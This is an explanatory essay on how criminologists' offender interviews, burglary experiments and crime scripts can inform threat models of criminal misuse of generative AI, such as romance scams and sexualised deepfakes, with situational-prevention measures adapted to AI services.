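# Using offender accounts and crime scripts to anticipate misuse of generative AI

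## What offender accounts, crime scripts and threat models are

Criminologists use offender accounts and crime scripts to work out how people commit crimes. In an offender account, someone who has committed a crime describes, or shows a researcher, how they chose, planned and carried it out. Criminologists call the view of crime in these accounts the "offender perspective". A crime script describes one type of crime step by step, from preparation to aftermath, including the people, tools, places and decisions at each step. Analysts assemble crime scripts from offender accounts, police files and other available records.

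People who work on AI safety write a similar document, the threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, for what purpose, by what steps and with what harm. They often begin by asking what an AI model could do for a criminal, whereas criminologists begin by asking what a criminal would find worth doing. The answers can be very different.

In a romance scam, somebody courts a stranger online under a false identity and then asks for money. A model that writes good love letters could help, but whether scammers use it depends on how much time and money they already spend on letters, and on whether writing them is what limits the scams. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes this point using ordinary risk assessment, in which an analyst identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad it will be. Testing a model's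 abilities identifies the hazard and helps to estimate its frequency. That frequency also depends on whether the technology saves criminals money, lets them attack more people at once, removes the need for skill, or helps them get past existing defences.

Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people's passwords and other private data. Several studies had shown that language models wrote such messages well. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that counts attacks saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If the group was right, phishing was limited more by the supply of web addresses than by the ability to write messages. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are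 weak evidence of how much phishing involves AI today. But they are a reason not to assume that a crime becomes more common when models can help commit it.

The economics behind this predate generative AI. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research paper, starts from the fact that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although almost all of them have some weakness that an attacker could exploit. An attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a victim's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the names are worth. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applied similar reasoning to email fraud. Scammers lose money on every hour they spend on someone who will never pay. An absurd opening message can therefore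 be profitable, because sceptical people ignore it and those who reply are more likely to pay. So a test that scores AI-written emails by how convincing they are may measure something that the scammer does not want.

But Herley's argument depends on conversations taking up the scammer's time. Where a model can keep up a conversation for almost no money or effort, an unproductive target wastes little of that time, and the scammer can tell a more plausible story. The methods worth using change with the technology, so an answer from 2012 will not hold for 2026. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives a more recent one, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found that beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they already had ready-made programs, while criminals took up AI sooner in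 schemes they had already largely automated, including some romance scams.

### The language of AI misuse

A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, images, sound or video using patterns learned from existing data. Misuse means using a system to cause harm on purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls malicious use. It includes a scammer getting a chatbot to write to a pensioner, but not a chatbot giving the pensioner bad financial advice by mistake, which is a malfunction.

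Romance fraud costs people in the United Kingdom about £106 million a year, according to police figures cited in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). Mai and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, divide such frauds into six stages: planning, finding out about targets, falsifying an identity, engaging the target, evading detection and scaling up. A threat model fills in those stages for a particular offender, such as someone who works alone, has few technical skills and wants money. Criminologists would call each stage a scene and the whole a track, the most specific level of a script, which covers one way of committing one crime in one kind of setting. A lone scammer on a dating app and an organised team follow different tracks.

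Many steps in a crime script are lawful in themselves, as *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) points out. The romance scam involves opening a dating profile, chatting for weeks and receiving a bank transfer, all of which honest people also do. A provider that sees only one of those steps may see nothing wrong.

Uplift is the help that a model gives an offender beyond what other available means would give. Before AI, romance scammers used other people's photographs, borrowed scripts and translation software. A model gives no uplift if it only duplicates these, however fluent it is, but it gives a lot if it lets one person keep up forty courtships in languages they do not speak. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as the internet alone. They also define marginal risk,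 the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new chatbot might add almost no marginal risk because a rival product already does the same job, even though the two products together have changed the crime.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model or its provider from assisting harm, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. A red team is a group that a developer asks to attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. A red teamer playing the romance scammer can show that a safeguard fails, but is paid whatever the outcome and can stop once the model has written the letter. The scammer still has to find someone to send it to, win their trust and collect the money, and may give up at any point because it is too much trouble.

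### The rational choice perspective

The rational choice perspective holds that offenders make that decision by weighing effort, risk and reward, within limits of time, knowledge and emotion. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a paper for the British Home Office, assumes that people offend for a purpose, even if it is short-sighted. Offenders rarely know everything they stand to gain or lose. They think mostly about what is in front of them, such as the chance that someone will interrupt, and much less about a possible prison sentence later.

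The perspective uses "rational" in a limited sense. *The Reasoning Criminal*, the book that made it widely known, draws heavily on psychological research into error and bias, and on the idea of bounded rationality, which means making do with limited information and limited powers of thought. A scammer who wastes a month on someone with no savings has still made a choice, though a poor one. A review of the book complains that readers often mistake it for a theory of criminals as competent calculators who always maximise their gains, an idea that critics rightly find implausible.

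An offender's choice of target depends on their purpose, so Felson and Clarke insist on studying very specific crimes. Joyriders pick cars that accelerate well, thieves who deal in parts may pick older models, and people who only want to get home take whichever car is handiest. The law may treat all three alike, but a measure that stops one may not stop another. People also misuse image generators for different purposes. A romance scammer wants a believable face for a false profile. A person who commits sexualised deepfake abuse (making, sharing or threatening to share AI-altered sexual images of someone without their consent) may want to humiliate a former partner or amuse friends. Making false profiles less profitable would not deter that person.

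Humiliation and showing off seem less calculated than fraud, and violence is even harder to fit into the perspective. Felson and Clarke respond with the example of a pub fight. A man comes back from the toilet to find someone in his chair, feels that he looks weak in front of the others, asks rudely for the chair and gets a rude answer. The fight that follows looks stupid the next morning, but it made sense to him at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the perspective as a way of asking questions, but it weakens it as a theory, because almost anything a person does can be made to look sensible from their own point of view.

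### Five ways to prevent a crime

If offenders respond to effort, risk and reward, changing these should change how much crime there is. Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it, rather than the people themselves. Felson and Clarke listed four aims in 1998: to increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards and remove excuses.

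Cornish and Clarke (2003) added a fifth, "reduce provocations", in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, which also lengthened the list of techniques from 16 to 25. They were responding to the criminologist Richard Wortley, who had objected that situations can create the wish to offend as well as the chance, through crowding, frustration or the urging of friends. They still gave provocations less weight than opportunities, arguing that no crime can happen without an opportunity, whereas provocations mostly push people who are already inclined to offend into doing so, or wear down people in places they cannot leave, such as prisons. They also admitted that nobody could say how many offenders a situation had provoked.

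The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists all 25 techniques with everyday examples. The table pairs one example from each family with an invented counterpart for generative AI.

| Family | Everyday example | Example for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Trained refusals that leave a scammer to write the appeals for money unaided |
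| Increase the risks | Better street lighting | Monitoring that flags an account with dozens of courtships under way |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that spoil stolen clothes | Watermarks that let a dating service remove a generated portrait before it earns anything |
| Reduce provocations | Quick repair of vandalism, to discourage imitation | A public gallery that leaves out altered pictures of real people, to discourage imitation |
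| Remove excuses | Signs saying "Shoplifting is stealing" | A notice, when a user uploads a photograph of someone, that sexual images made without consent are abuse |

The families overlap. A watermark, for example, also raises the scammer's risk, which in this scheme means the risk of getting caught. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* explains that offenders can do little about their punishment once caught but can do a good deal to avoid capture by being careful, so situational prevention does not try to change punishments. Removing excuses counters neutralisations, the justifications that let an offender break a rule without feeling guilty. Someone who alters a classmate's photograph can tell himself that the picture is fake and so hurts nobody, and the notice makes that harder to believe.

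Cornish and Clarke may have ranked provocations too low for some kinds of AI misuse. Hughes and colleagues describe the early 2026 controversy over the image generator Grok, which its makers promoted as having few restrictions on sexual content and built into the social network X. Users made sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok removed almost all the effort, which fits the traditional account. But a social network can also supply an audience and examples to copy, which are the kinds of provocation Wortley emphasised.

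The usual objection to situational prevention is that offenders, when blocked, will switch to another target, place, time or method, which criminologists call displacement. Felson and Clarke reported that evaluations had usually found little displacement and had never found it to be complete. That evidence came from car parks, shops and telephones, though, and switching to a different AI model can take less effort than walking to a different street. Some models that anyone can download have had their safeguards removed. However, Hughes and colleagues found that the criminals in their data mostly used mainstream products, and they saw encouraging signs that safeguards were holding back some new harms.

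### Whose experience

Threat modelers who want to know how a crime works look for people with experience of it, but what those people know depends on their role. Someone who has committed romance fraud knows how it began, which attempts failed and what made them give up on a target. A victim knows how the lie became believable and what the loss did to them, but never saw the preparation. Police officers, fraud investigators and content moderators know many cases, but only those that somebody reported or a filter caught. A moderator may have seen thousands of pieces of AI-CSAM (child sexual abuse material made or altered with generative AI) without learning how anyone came to make it.

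What professionals notice also depends on their duties. Cornish's 1994 paper, *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, gives the example of organised car theft, where police concentrated on how thieves disguised stolen vehicles, because that helped to detect them, and paid less attention to information that might have prevented the thefts. The experts who checked Mai and colleagues' fraud scenarios were police and policy officials. Mai and colleagues also drew on other work for their list of stages, including a script of romance scams from the victim's perspective.

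"Person with abuse experience" can mean someone who has committed abuse or someone who has suffered it, and some people belong to both groups. An organisation that wants to consult or employ such people has to know which it means.

### Two claims to test

The case for using offender accounts and crime scripts in AI threat modelling rests on two claims. The first is that offenders know things that designers and police do not. Ekblom argues in *Gearing Up Against Crime* that when designers fail to foresee the criminal use of their products, they leave a "legacy" of crime that victims and society have to live with, and that later repairs never work as efficiently as protection built in from the start. This shows a gap in what designers know, but not that offenders can fill it, since they may forget, boast or lie, or may tell the police nothing new. An offender's account is useful when it contains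 something true that a competent designer or detective would have missed.

The other claim is that breaking a crime into steps shows where to stop it. Cornish argued that people designing prevention measures had worked from fragments of information and so focused on a few obvious points, such as the choice of target, and missed others in the full sequence. In the romance scam, the obvious place for an AI company to intervene is the letter. A script also includes the false profile and the payment, where a dating service or a bank may be better placed to act. But Cornish conceded that simple measures, such as restricting access or hardening a target, often work without a detailed account of the crime. A fair test of scripts would therefore compare the measures an analyst finds with a script to those the same analyst would have thought of without one.

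## What criminologists learned by interviewing and testing offenders

Burglary is the best test of whether offenders know things that designers and police do not, because criminologists have studied it so thoroughly. They have interviewed burglars in prison and on the street, gone back with them to houses they had broken into, and watched them burgle simulated ones. Their findings are consistent about what makes a house look like a good target, but less so about how much burglars plan.

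### Interviews in prison and on the street

Bennett and Wright (1984), in *Constraints to Burglary*, studied 128 people convicted of residential burglary in 1981, selected from the files of custodial institutions in southern England. They asked how much the burglars had worried about arrest and punishment when they were last offending. They also showed some of the burglars videotapes or photographs of houses and asked which they would choose to burgle. The burglars cared most about how easily other people could see them (surveillability) and about signs that someone was at home. Most had not expected to get caught, and some did not mind a short sentence because prison was familiar.

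Bennett (1989), in *Burglars' Choice of Targets*, found that visible signs of risk, such as dogs, alarms and neighbours, mattered more to 128 prisoners and 40 offenders on probation than the likely takings or the difficulty of getting in. This fits the rational choice perspective's emphasis on immediate risks. But the study used photographs of unfamiliar houses, which gave the offenders only visible signs to go on, so it may have exaggerated how much burglars rely on them.

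Research in St Louis, Missouri, suggests that it did. In *Snowball's Chance in Hell*, Wright, Decker and colleagues (1992) explained how they found 105 active burglars. They hired a former offender who still had contacts among criminals, rather than ask police and probation officers for names. The burglars he brought in suggested others, a method called snowball sampling. In a review of *Burglars on the Job*, the 1994 book based on this research, Moran adds that the researchers promised each burglar $25 and that 18 of the 105 were women. Two thirds of the group averaged ten burglaries a year or fewer, while 7% averaged fifty or more.

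Wright and Decker took 70 of the burglars in their study to the site of a recent burglary and asked why they had chosen that building over similar ones nearby. *Choosing the Target* (Wright and Decker, 1996) reports that most of them already had a place in mind when they needed money in a hurry, and knew something reliable about the occupants' routine. They had usually noticed the place during an ordinary day and casually watched it since. Some knew the occupants or had a tip from someone who did.

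For *Residential Burglary*, a 1990 research report for the US National Institute of Justice, Cromwell, Olson and Avary used a similar method with 30 active burglars in a Texas city. They first interviewed each burglar in an office for three or four hours. On up to eight later outings, the burglar reconstructed past burglaries at the houses themselves and rated houses that other burglars had burgled or rejected as too risky. Many described careful planning in the office, but more than three quarters of the burglaries they reconstructed at the houses were opportunistic. In these cases, the burglar had happened to pass at the right moment, had once visited the house for a lawful reason, or had been driving around looking for a chance.

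Bennett and Wright had classed only 7% of a sample of 117 burglars as opportunists, but much of the apparent disagreement with Cromwell and colleagues comes from definitions. Bennett and Wright counted only burglars who saw a chance and took it immediately, and put those who went out searching in a separate category. Cromwell and colleagues counted both as opportunists, even if the burglar came back a week later with friends. By that standard, many of the St Louis burglars, who had spotted their targets while going about their day, might count as opportunists too. The difference between what the Texas burglars described in the office and what they showed at the houses is more troubling than this disagreement, because the same people gave both accounts.

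### Burglars in simulated houses

Experiments avoid some of this difficulty by comparing how burglars and other people respond to the same situation. Wright, Logie and Decker (1995), in *Criminal Expertise and Offender Decision Making*, showed photographs of houses to active burglars and to 35 non-offenders and asked which would make attractive targets. They then gave both groups a surprise memory test, using pictures with some physical features altered. The burglars had attended to a different mix of features and were better at recognising the ones that mattered for burglary. Differences in age, sex, race and social class did not explain this.

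In *New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments* (2015), Nee, White and colleagues had six former burglars, each with several hundred burglaries behind them, and six postgraduate students carry out mock burglaries of a real house and a simple computer model of it. In the real house, participants touched whatever they would have stolen while a head-mounted camera recorded their route. Householders were reluctant to lend their homes to former burglars, so a police force supplied a house it normally used for interviews.

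In the real house, the burglars spent a median of 58% of their time in the areas with the most valuable goods, compared with 20% for the students. The effect size (r) was .80, about as large as a sample of twelve can produce. In the computer model, the figures were 44% and 37% (r = .54). In both versions, all six burglars went in at the back and all six students at the front. The burglars' haul in the real house was worth nearly £1,000 more than the students', but with so few people that difference could have been due to chance.

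*Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test with 56 experienced burglars in prison, 50 prisoners with no experience of burglary and 55 non-offenders. The researchers recruited the non-offenders partly through job centres and community centres with food banks, so that the groups would have similar incomes and occupations. Everyone explored a virtual row of five terraced houses on a laptop, chose one and burgled it. The researchers told them to take as long as they would in real life and to remember that someone might disturb them.

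| Average or share in each group | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Number of items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The burglars looked around more than the non-offenders before choosing a house, but took about the same time, and they clearly preferred the end houses. They took fewer, smaller and lighter items, as people would if they expected to carry them down a street. About a quarter of the burglars found the three most valuable small items, which the researchers had hidden, compared with about a tenth of the non-offenders. But the goods the burglars took were not worth more in total. Nee and colleagues explain that the non-offenders took large televisions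 and computers that nobody could plausibly have carried away. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the study had predicted that the burglars would be more efficient.

Most of the differences were small. The effect size (partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that group membership accounts for) was .04 for both the weight and the volume of the goods. The paper reports .43 for the distance covered outside, which would be a very large effect, but the test statistic beside it implies about .04. For the difference in entry point, the paper reports a .04 probability that chance alone would produce such a difference, but its own figures give about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. Entering at the back had separated burglars from students perfectly in 2015, but it separated the groups only loosely in the larger study.

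The way Nee and colleagues picked their experts was also partly circular. Few criminals have records that reflect what they have done, so the researchers relied partly on how knowledgeably each person talked about burglary, including during the virtual burglary that tested their expertise. The circularity matters less for the measures that the computer recorded, such as distance and weight, but people who talk well about burglary may still not be typical of those who commit it.

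Later experiments used virtual streets to test what deters burglars. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) asked 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 university students to look for a target in a virtual neighbourhood. Some saw a resident who was only present, and others saw one who intervened. The presence of a resident deterred both burglars and students. In *Assessing the deterrent effect of symbolic guardianship through neighbourhood watch signs*, Otte tested signs on groups of the same size and found that they made both burglars and non-offenders think residents were more likely to step in. When the right choice is this obvious even to people with no experience of burglary, a designer could learn as much from students as from burglars.

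### Expertise and its limits

Psychologists use "expertise" to mean the skill and knowledge gained from practice in one field. Nee and colleagues divide it into three parts. Experts notice relevant cues without trying. With practice, they group those cues into patterns in long-term memory, called schemas, which guide their responses. Eventually they respond automatically, as a driver changes gear, which frees their attention for anything unexpected. One burglar in the 2019 study compared it to doing the crossword in the same newspaper until you know what sort of clues the setter writes.

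Interviews partly support this. Nee and Meenaghan interviewed 50 experienced burglars for *Expert decision making in burglars* (2006). Of these, 45 had a predictable way of searching a house, and 37 described their searches in terms that suggested they did them automatically. Burglars in other studies described scanning streets on their way home without quite meaning to, which some called "half-looking".

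If this is right, burglars cannot fully explain their own choices, just as a driver may know that he braked but not which movement at the edge of the road made him do it. A burglar who says that a house "looked right" may be honestly reporting everything he was aware of. If an interviewer presses him for reasons, he will probably find some, and they may be the reasons any sensible person would give. Cromwell and colleagues similarly argued that burglars may be unable to describe the template against which they compare each house.

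Researchers have tried to collect accounts closer to the moment of decision. Taylor, in *PAUSED for Thought*, had two convicted burglars think aloud at places where burglary was common. The 2019 experiment also encouraged people to talk as they went. The 2015 experiment did not, because the researchers thought talking would add mental effort and make the burglary unrealistic. Instead, they played back the video afterwards and asked participants to comment on it. Neither method is perfect, but both let the researcher compare what a person says with a record of what they did.

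In a virtual burglary, no resident comes home and the burglar doesn't risk prison. Many of the burglars also noticed that all five houses were the same inside. Their expertise is closer to an ordinary driver's than to a chess champion's, and most were not specialists. Of the 51 burglars in the 2019 study who talked about their other crimes, only three said they committed nothing but burglary.

Burglary also depends on physical surroundings, so some findings about it may not apply to online crime. But Nee and colleagues cite earlier research on the technical knowledge of computer hackers and the social skill of some identity thieves, so practice probably matters there too. A romance scammer who has read thousands of first replies may recognise a promising one in seconds but, like a burglar, struggle to explain how. If his messages survive, he could go through the actual conversation with a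 researcher, whereas a burglar has to recall what he saw from the pavement.

### How far to believe a burglar

Prison interviews reach only offenders who got caught, and those offenders may be less competent than the rest. Of the 105 burglars in the St Louis research, 44 had never been arrested for burglary and another 35 had been arrested but not convicted. Those who had never been arrested offended more often, and had committed more burglaries in their lives, than those who had. A study of convicted burglars in the same city would have missed many of the most active offenders.

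Nee and colleagues reply that burglars are often in prison for something else. Of the 56 burglars in their study, 17 reported no burglary conviction, and the researchers found none for them. The researchers also cite reviews in which imprisoned and active burglars in several countries described the cues they use in much the same way. The English prisoners and the active Texan burglars both put occupancy and surveillability near the top. Prison interviews therefore seem reliable about what burglars look for, but much less reliable about how often they offend or how good they are at it.

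Interviews with offenders also miss people who were deterred from offending, even when researchers recruit on the street. Bennett and Wright concluded that the threat of punishment had not deterred their 128 burglars. That is true but tells us little about deterrence, because anyone the threat had deterred would not have been in the sample. Interviews with people who misuse AI have the same gap if they leave out those who gave up when a safeguard stopped them.

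Cromwell and colleagues were more worried that burglars later describe their crimes as more planned than they were. They called this "retrospective rationalism" and thought it could explain why earlier researchers, who had mostly interviewed prisoners, found so much planning. Burglars admire professionalism and remember themselves as professional. Similarly, a police officer explaining how he questions suspects will tend to describe the official procedure, even if he doesn't follow it.

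Taking burglars back to the house reduced this problem but did not remove it. As Nee and colleagues note, an interview outside a burgled house is still an interview and depends on memory. The office interviews in Texas also asked burglars about burglary in general, including how they would carry out a hypothetical one. Most people describe their general habits more flatteringly than their last attempt. An interviewer can avoid some of this simply by asking about one particular crime, in the order it happened, and about what went wrong.

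Some offenders lie outright. According to Moran, prisoners suspect that whatever they tell a researcher will reach the officials who decide on parole, and almost all of them say that they have learned their lesson. Offenders who are not in prison have less reason to say this, but they can still boast. Cromwell and colleagues suggested checking a burglar's account against police records of when and where the burglary happened, how he got in and what went missing. If those details were right, they thought, his account of his planning deserved more trust. This check is sensible but limited, because a burglar can correctly remember what he stole and still misdescribe why he chose the house. Cromwell and colleagues also showed transcripts to a retired burglar whom local police considered the most professional in town, and found that he was nearly always right about who was lying.

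Nee and colleagues could check official records for 20 of their 56 burglars and found burglary convictions for 18. The convictions support the claim to be a burglar but are weak evidence of how many burglaries each had committed. Forty-one of the 56 would not say how many. Offenders' descriptions of how they work are probably more trustworthy than the totals they report.

Paying for interviews attracts people with no experience of the crime. In Texas, one woman earned $50 for each burglar she introduced to researchers. She brought in three heroin users who were not burglars and took half of what the researchers paid them. The three knew enough from prison and street talk to get through the first interview. The researchers became suspicious after the second session, which was the first visit to actual houses, and the three confessed during the third. Several other people also lied about their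 experience. The researchers caught only one of the impostors before a second interview, so a single interview with nothing to check it against would have missed nearly all of them. Anyone who pays for accounts of AI misuse should expect impostors too, and should ask for something that only a person with experience could show.

Drugs and strong feelings appear to undermine much of the rational choice perspective. All 30 of the Texas burglars used illegal drugs, and 28 said they took drugs or alcohol before a burglary when they could, often to calm their nerves. Cromwell and colleagues asked them to rate houses as targets when sober and when on drugs. Burglars on cocaine found houses more attractive than sober burglars did, and those on heroin or marijuana found them less so. On one outing, two men who usually agreed gave quite different ratings because one was high on cocaine and ignored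 a large dog, neighbours standing outside and clear signs that people were at home. A week later, when both were in a similar state, they agreed almost exactly.

These burglars therefore still judged risk while on drugs, but judged it differently, which is compatible with the limited rationality that the rational choice perspective assumes. Their motives also varied. About 30% of the Texas burglars had committed at least one burglary for revenge, usually gaining little from it, and Cromwell and colleagues concluded that younger, less experienced burglars were more inclined to offend for the thrill. A burglar looking back after ten years may therefore give his present reasons for something he first did for fun. He may also remember it badly if he was drunk or high at the time and is sober in the interview, although Cromwell and colleagues only speculated about this, based on laboratory research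 on memory.

### What the burglars knew that others had missed

The best example from Texas is the garden fence. Most houses in the area had a solid fence around the back yard, six to eight feet high, which gave the owners privacy but also hid burglars. Cromwell and colleagues advised people to replace such fences with ones that neighbours could see through, or to lower them to four feet, whereas a designer who thought of a fence only as a barrier would have made it taller.

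The Texas burglars thought that good locks deterred many people, but estimated that the occupants of more than half the houses they entered had left doors and windows unlocked. Burglars in the other studies that Nee and colleagues reviewed also tended to discount security devices because people make mistakes with them. A manufacturer who tests a lock by attacking it will not find out that its owner seldom locks it.

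There is some evidence that police also lack this knowledge. Nee and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which young burglars were best at remembering the features of houses that matter for burglary, followed by other offenders, police officers and then students. Wright, Logie and Decker concluded from their study with photographs that law-abiding people are sometimes wrong about what prevents a burglary.

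But the advantage was not always large. When Cromwell and colleagues asked students to rate houses that burglars had either hit or rejected, the students told them apart about as well as the burglars did. Researchers can also learn a good deal from records alone. The same team compared 300 burgled houses with 300 that had no reported burglary, and correctly sorted most of them using facts such as the speed of the traffic, the distance to the nearest school or stop sign, and whether there was a garage.

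The burglars then explained why the records showed more burglaries at houses with no garage or with an open carport. Anyone passing could see whether the car was there. Knowing this, a householder can, for example, leave a car in the drive, whereas the statistics alone might have suggested building a garage. Offender accounts seem most valuable for explaining what such patterns mean.

It is harder to show that such knowledge has prevented burglaries. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a suggestion by Nee and Meenaghan that builders could alter the usual internal layout of houses to confuse burglars who search by habit. This follows from the theory of expertise, but residents would have to live with the unusual layout, and a confused burglar might just take longer. The advice about fences is cheaper and more plausible. Researchers could first test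 it on burglars in the virtual streets, but they would still need to lower real fences and count burglaries to find out whether it works.

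## How crime scripts are built and how far they can be trusted

A burglar's account of why he chose a house describes one crime. Before a designer or a police force can use a few dozen such accounts, someone has to decide which details to keep, how to order them and which differences between burglars matter. Cornish proposed a method for this, crime scripting, in 1994. Criminologists have since scripted crimes as different as pickpocketing and the ivory trade, but they have done much less to test whether two analysts would write the same script of the same crime.

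### From the restaurant to the underground

Cornish took the idea from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who had studied how people understand stories and how a computer might do the same. If a woman in a story orders fish and later pays the bill, readers assume she ate the fish, because they know what normally happens in a restaurant: people enter, wait for a table, get a menu, order, eat, ask for the bill, pay and leave. Schank and Abelson called this kind of knowledge a script. It has roles (the customer and the waiter), props (the menu and the bill) and a location. It also has tracks, which are different versions of the routine, such as those for a fast-food restaurant and an expensive one.

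Cornish thought that practised offenders might organise their knowledge in much the same way. Like the burglars who searched houses by habit, they may leave out steps when they describe a routine crime. Cornish therefore proposed a "universal script", a standard sequence of nine scenes that an analyst can compare with any offender's account. If a mugger doesn't mention how he prepared or what he did afterwards, the interviewer can notice the missing scenes and ask about them.

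Cornish's first worked example is a mugging on an underground railway, which he borrowed from Ekblom. The table gives a simplified version, with one possible preventive measure for each scene. The wording and measures are illustrative.

| Scene | What happens | A measure that might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The muggers meet and agree where to go | Supervision of places where muggers are known to gather |
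| Entry | They go into the station | Staffed ticket barriers |
| Pre-condition | They wait for a quiet moment | Staff who speak to people who let several trains pass |
| Instrumental pre-condition | They choose a passenger | A waiting area within sight of staff |
| Instrumental initiation | They move in | Corridors without blind corners |
| Instrumental actualisation | They threaten or attack the passenger | An alarm within reach |
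| Doing | They take the valuables | Phones that the owner can disable |
| Post-condition | They get away from the victim | Cameras that let staff follow them through the station |
| Exit | They leave the station | Barriers that require a ticket to get out |

The railway can do most of this, but only a phone company can make a stolen phone useless. Cornish left out some later scenes, in which the muggers get rid of jewellery and credit cards. If an analyst added those scenes, jewellers and banks would have a part in prevention too.

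Measures can also backfire. Cornish repeats Ekblom's observation that thieves watched passengers read posters warning about pickpockets and then pat the pocket that held their wallet.

The nine scenes have proved awkward to use. Ekblom and Gill, who reviewed the method two decades later, found that sorting actions into them seemed to take more work than analysing the crime itself. Most researchers now use fewer scenes, which they may also call phases, stages or steps. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* found a few cybercrime scripts with only three. A shorter list is easier to fill in, but it gives the analyst fewer prompts to look for missing information.

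### Levels and variations

Cornish arranged scripts in levels of generality. The underground mugging is a "track" within the script of robbery from the person. That script belongs to robbery in general (a "protoscript"), which belongs to theft of property (a "metascript"). The universal script is at the top. An analyst who moves up a level can cover more crimes but has to drop details that prevention may depend on. For example, a script for robbery in general can't include a ticket barrier, because many robberies happen in shops.

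He therefore advised analysts to start with one actual crime, add similar ones, and generalise slowly. He distrusted broad categories based on one or two shared features and "armchair speculation". He considered even a track tentative, because offenders change their techniques.

The number of possible variations is a more basic problem. Cornish illustrated it with "ringing", in which thieves steal a car and disguise it for resale. The crime has five main scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If there are two ways to carry out each scene, there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to commit the crime. A crime with ten decisions and three options at each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. No analyst could write all of those down, and offenders settle on a few combinations that have worked before. Cornish thought the unused ones were still worth considering, because they can help an analyst anticipate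 displacement by suggesting what offenders might switch to when a new measure blocks their usual method.

The way people commit crimes also changes faster than the way they eat in restaurants. A waiter wants the customer to succeed, but a mugger's victim is unwilling and other people may intervene, so offenders have to adapt. They also copy one another. Cornish suggested that joyriders who set fire to stolen cars had perhaps borrowed the practice from armed robbers or terrorists, who did it to destroy evidence, and had kept it for the excitement. A script that is accurate when written may therefore be wrong a few years later about what offenders do or why they do it.

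### Why failed crimes matter

Cornish wanted analysts to collect failed crimes as well as successful ones. For the theft of a fast car to show off in, he listed ways the thief's plan could fail at each scene. A completed theft proves that one route was open, while analysts can learn from an abandoned attempt where the obstacle was, whether the thief gave up or tried another car, and whether several small obstacles together stopped him when no single one would have.

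Some failures occur during successful crimes. In Cornish's script of another kind of car theft, the thief passes over cars with alarms and picks an older model. The police record would show the stolen car but not the cars that alarms had protected.

Offenders can describe crimes they abandoned, which is a strong reason to consult them. When a mugger goes home because the station platform is too busy, there is no victim or police report, and usually only he and his friends know that a crime was prevented. An analyst who relies on recorded crimes will therefore learn mostly about measures that failed.

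For a way to collect such accounts, Cornish looked to marketing researchers, who had asked people to describe how they bought, sold or complained about things, and then combined the answers into a typical sequence. He thought offenders should begin by talking freely too, preferably about a real crime, but that the interviewer would then have to press for the missing scenes. To do that well, the interviewer must already know a good deal about the crime. Cornish accepted that early scripts would have to be built up gradually, with each round of interviews guiding the next. An interviewer who asks about expected scenes may get answers that fit them, a risk Cornish did not discuss at that point.

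### Where scripters get their information

Most crime scripts draw less on offenders' accounts than Cornish might have hoped. For his doctoral thesis at University College London, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri reviewed work on crime scripts published between 1994 and 2016. He found 289 relevant publications, 61 of which contained a total of 100 original scripts. Of those 61, three used only information that the researchers had collected themselves, 25 combined such information with existing records, 22 used existing records alone, and 11 gave no source.

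The existing records included court documents, police reports, suspects' statements to police, official statistics and surveys. Each covers some scenes better than others. The victim of a mugging on the underground can describe the approach, the threat and the theft, but probably never noticed the muggers waiting. A camera may have recorded the wait but not the earlier meeting. The muggers know about the meeting and what they did with the stolen phone, but they may not know that the victim saw them coming and could not find an alarm.

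Romance-scam victims can supply more detail, because the courtship may last for months and they may still have every message. But they cannot know how many other people received the same opening message, whether several people wrote the replies or where the money went. People who saw through the scam early are also less likely to call themselves victims, so a script based only on victims' accounts tends to leave out the conversations in which the scam failed.

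Police and court files also have gaps because, as with car theft, officials concentrate on what helps them to detect and convict people. Dehghanniri describes a script of clandestine drug laboratories, based on court records. Its creators left gaps in their table of preventive measures for stages they had not learned enough about, which is more useful to readers than filling them with plausible guesses. They also warned that their sample was small and might not be typical.

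Police write down how offenders commit common crimes. Rogerson (2016), in *The Utility of Applying Textual Analysis to Descriptions of Offender Modus Operandi*, examined whether analysing the text of those descriptions could help prevent high-volume crime. These records cover far more crimes than interviewers could, but officers usually arrive after the offender has gone and can record only what they learn from the victim, the witnesses and the scene.

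Interviews with investigators can fill some of the gaps in the files. A detective who has worked on fifty cases may notice a pattern that no single file contains. But she may also fill a gap in one case with details from another, and she knows most about offenders who got caught.

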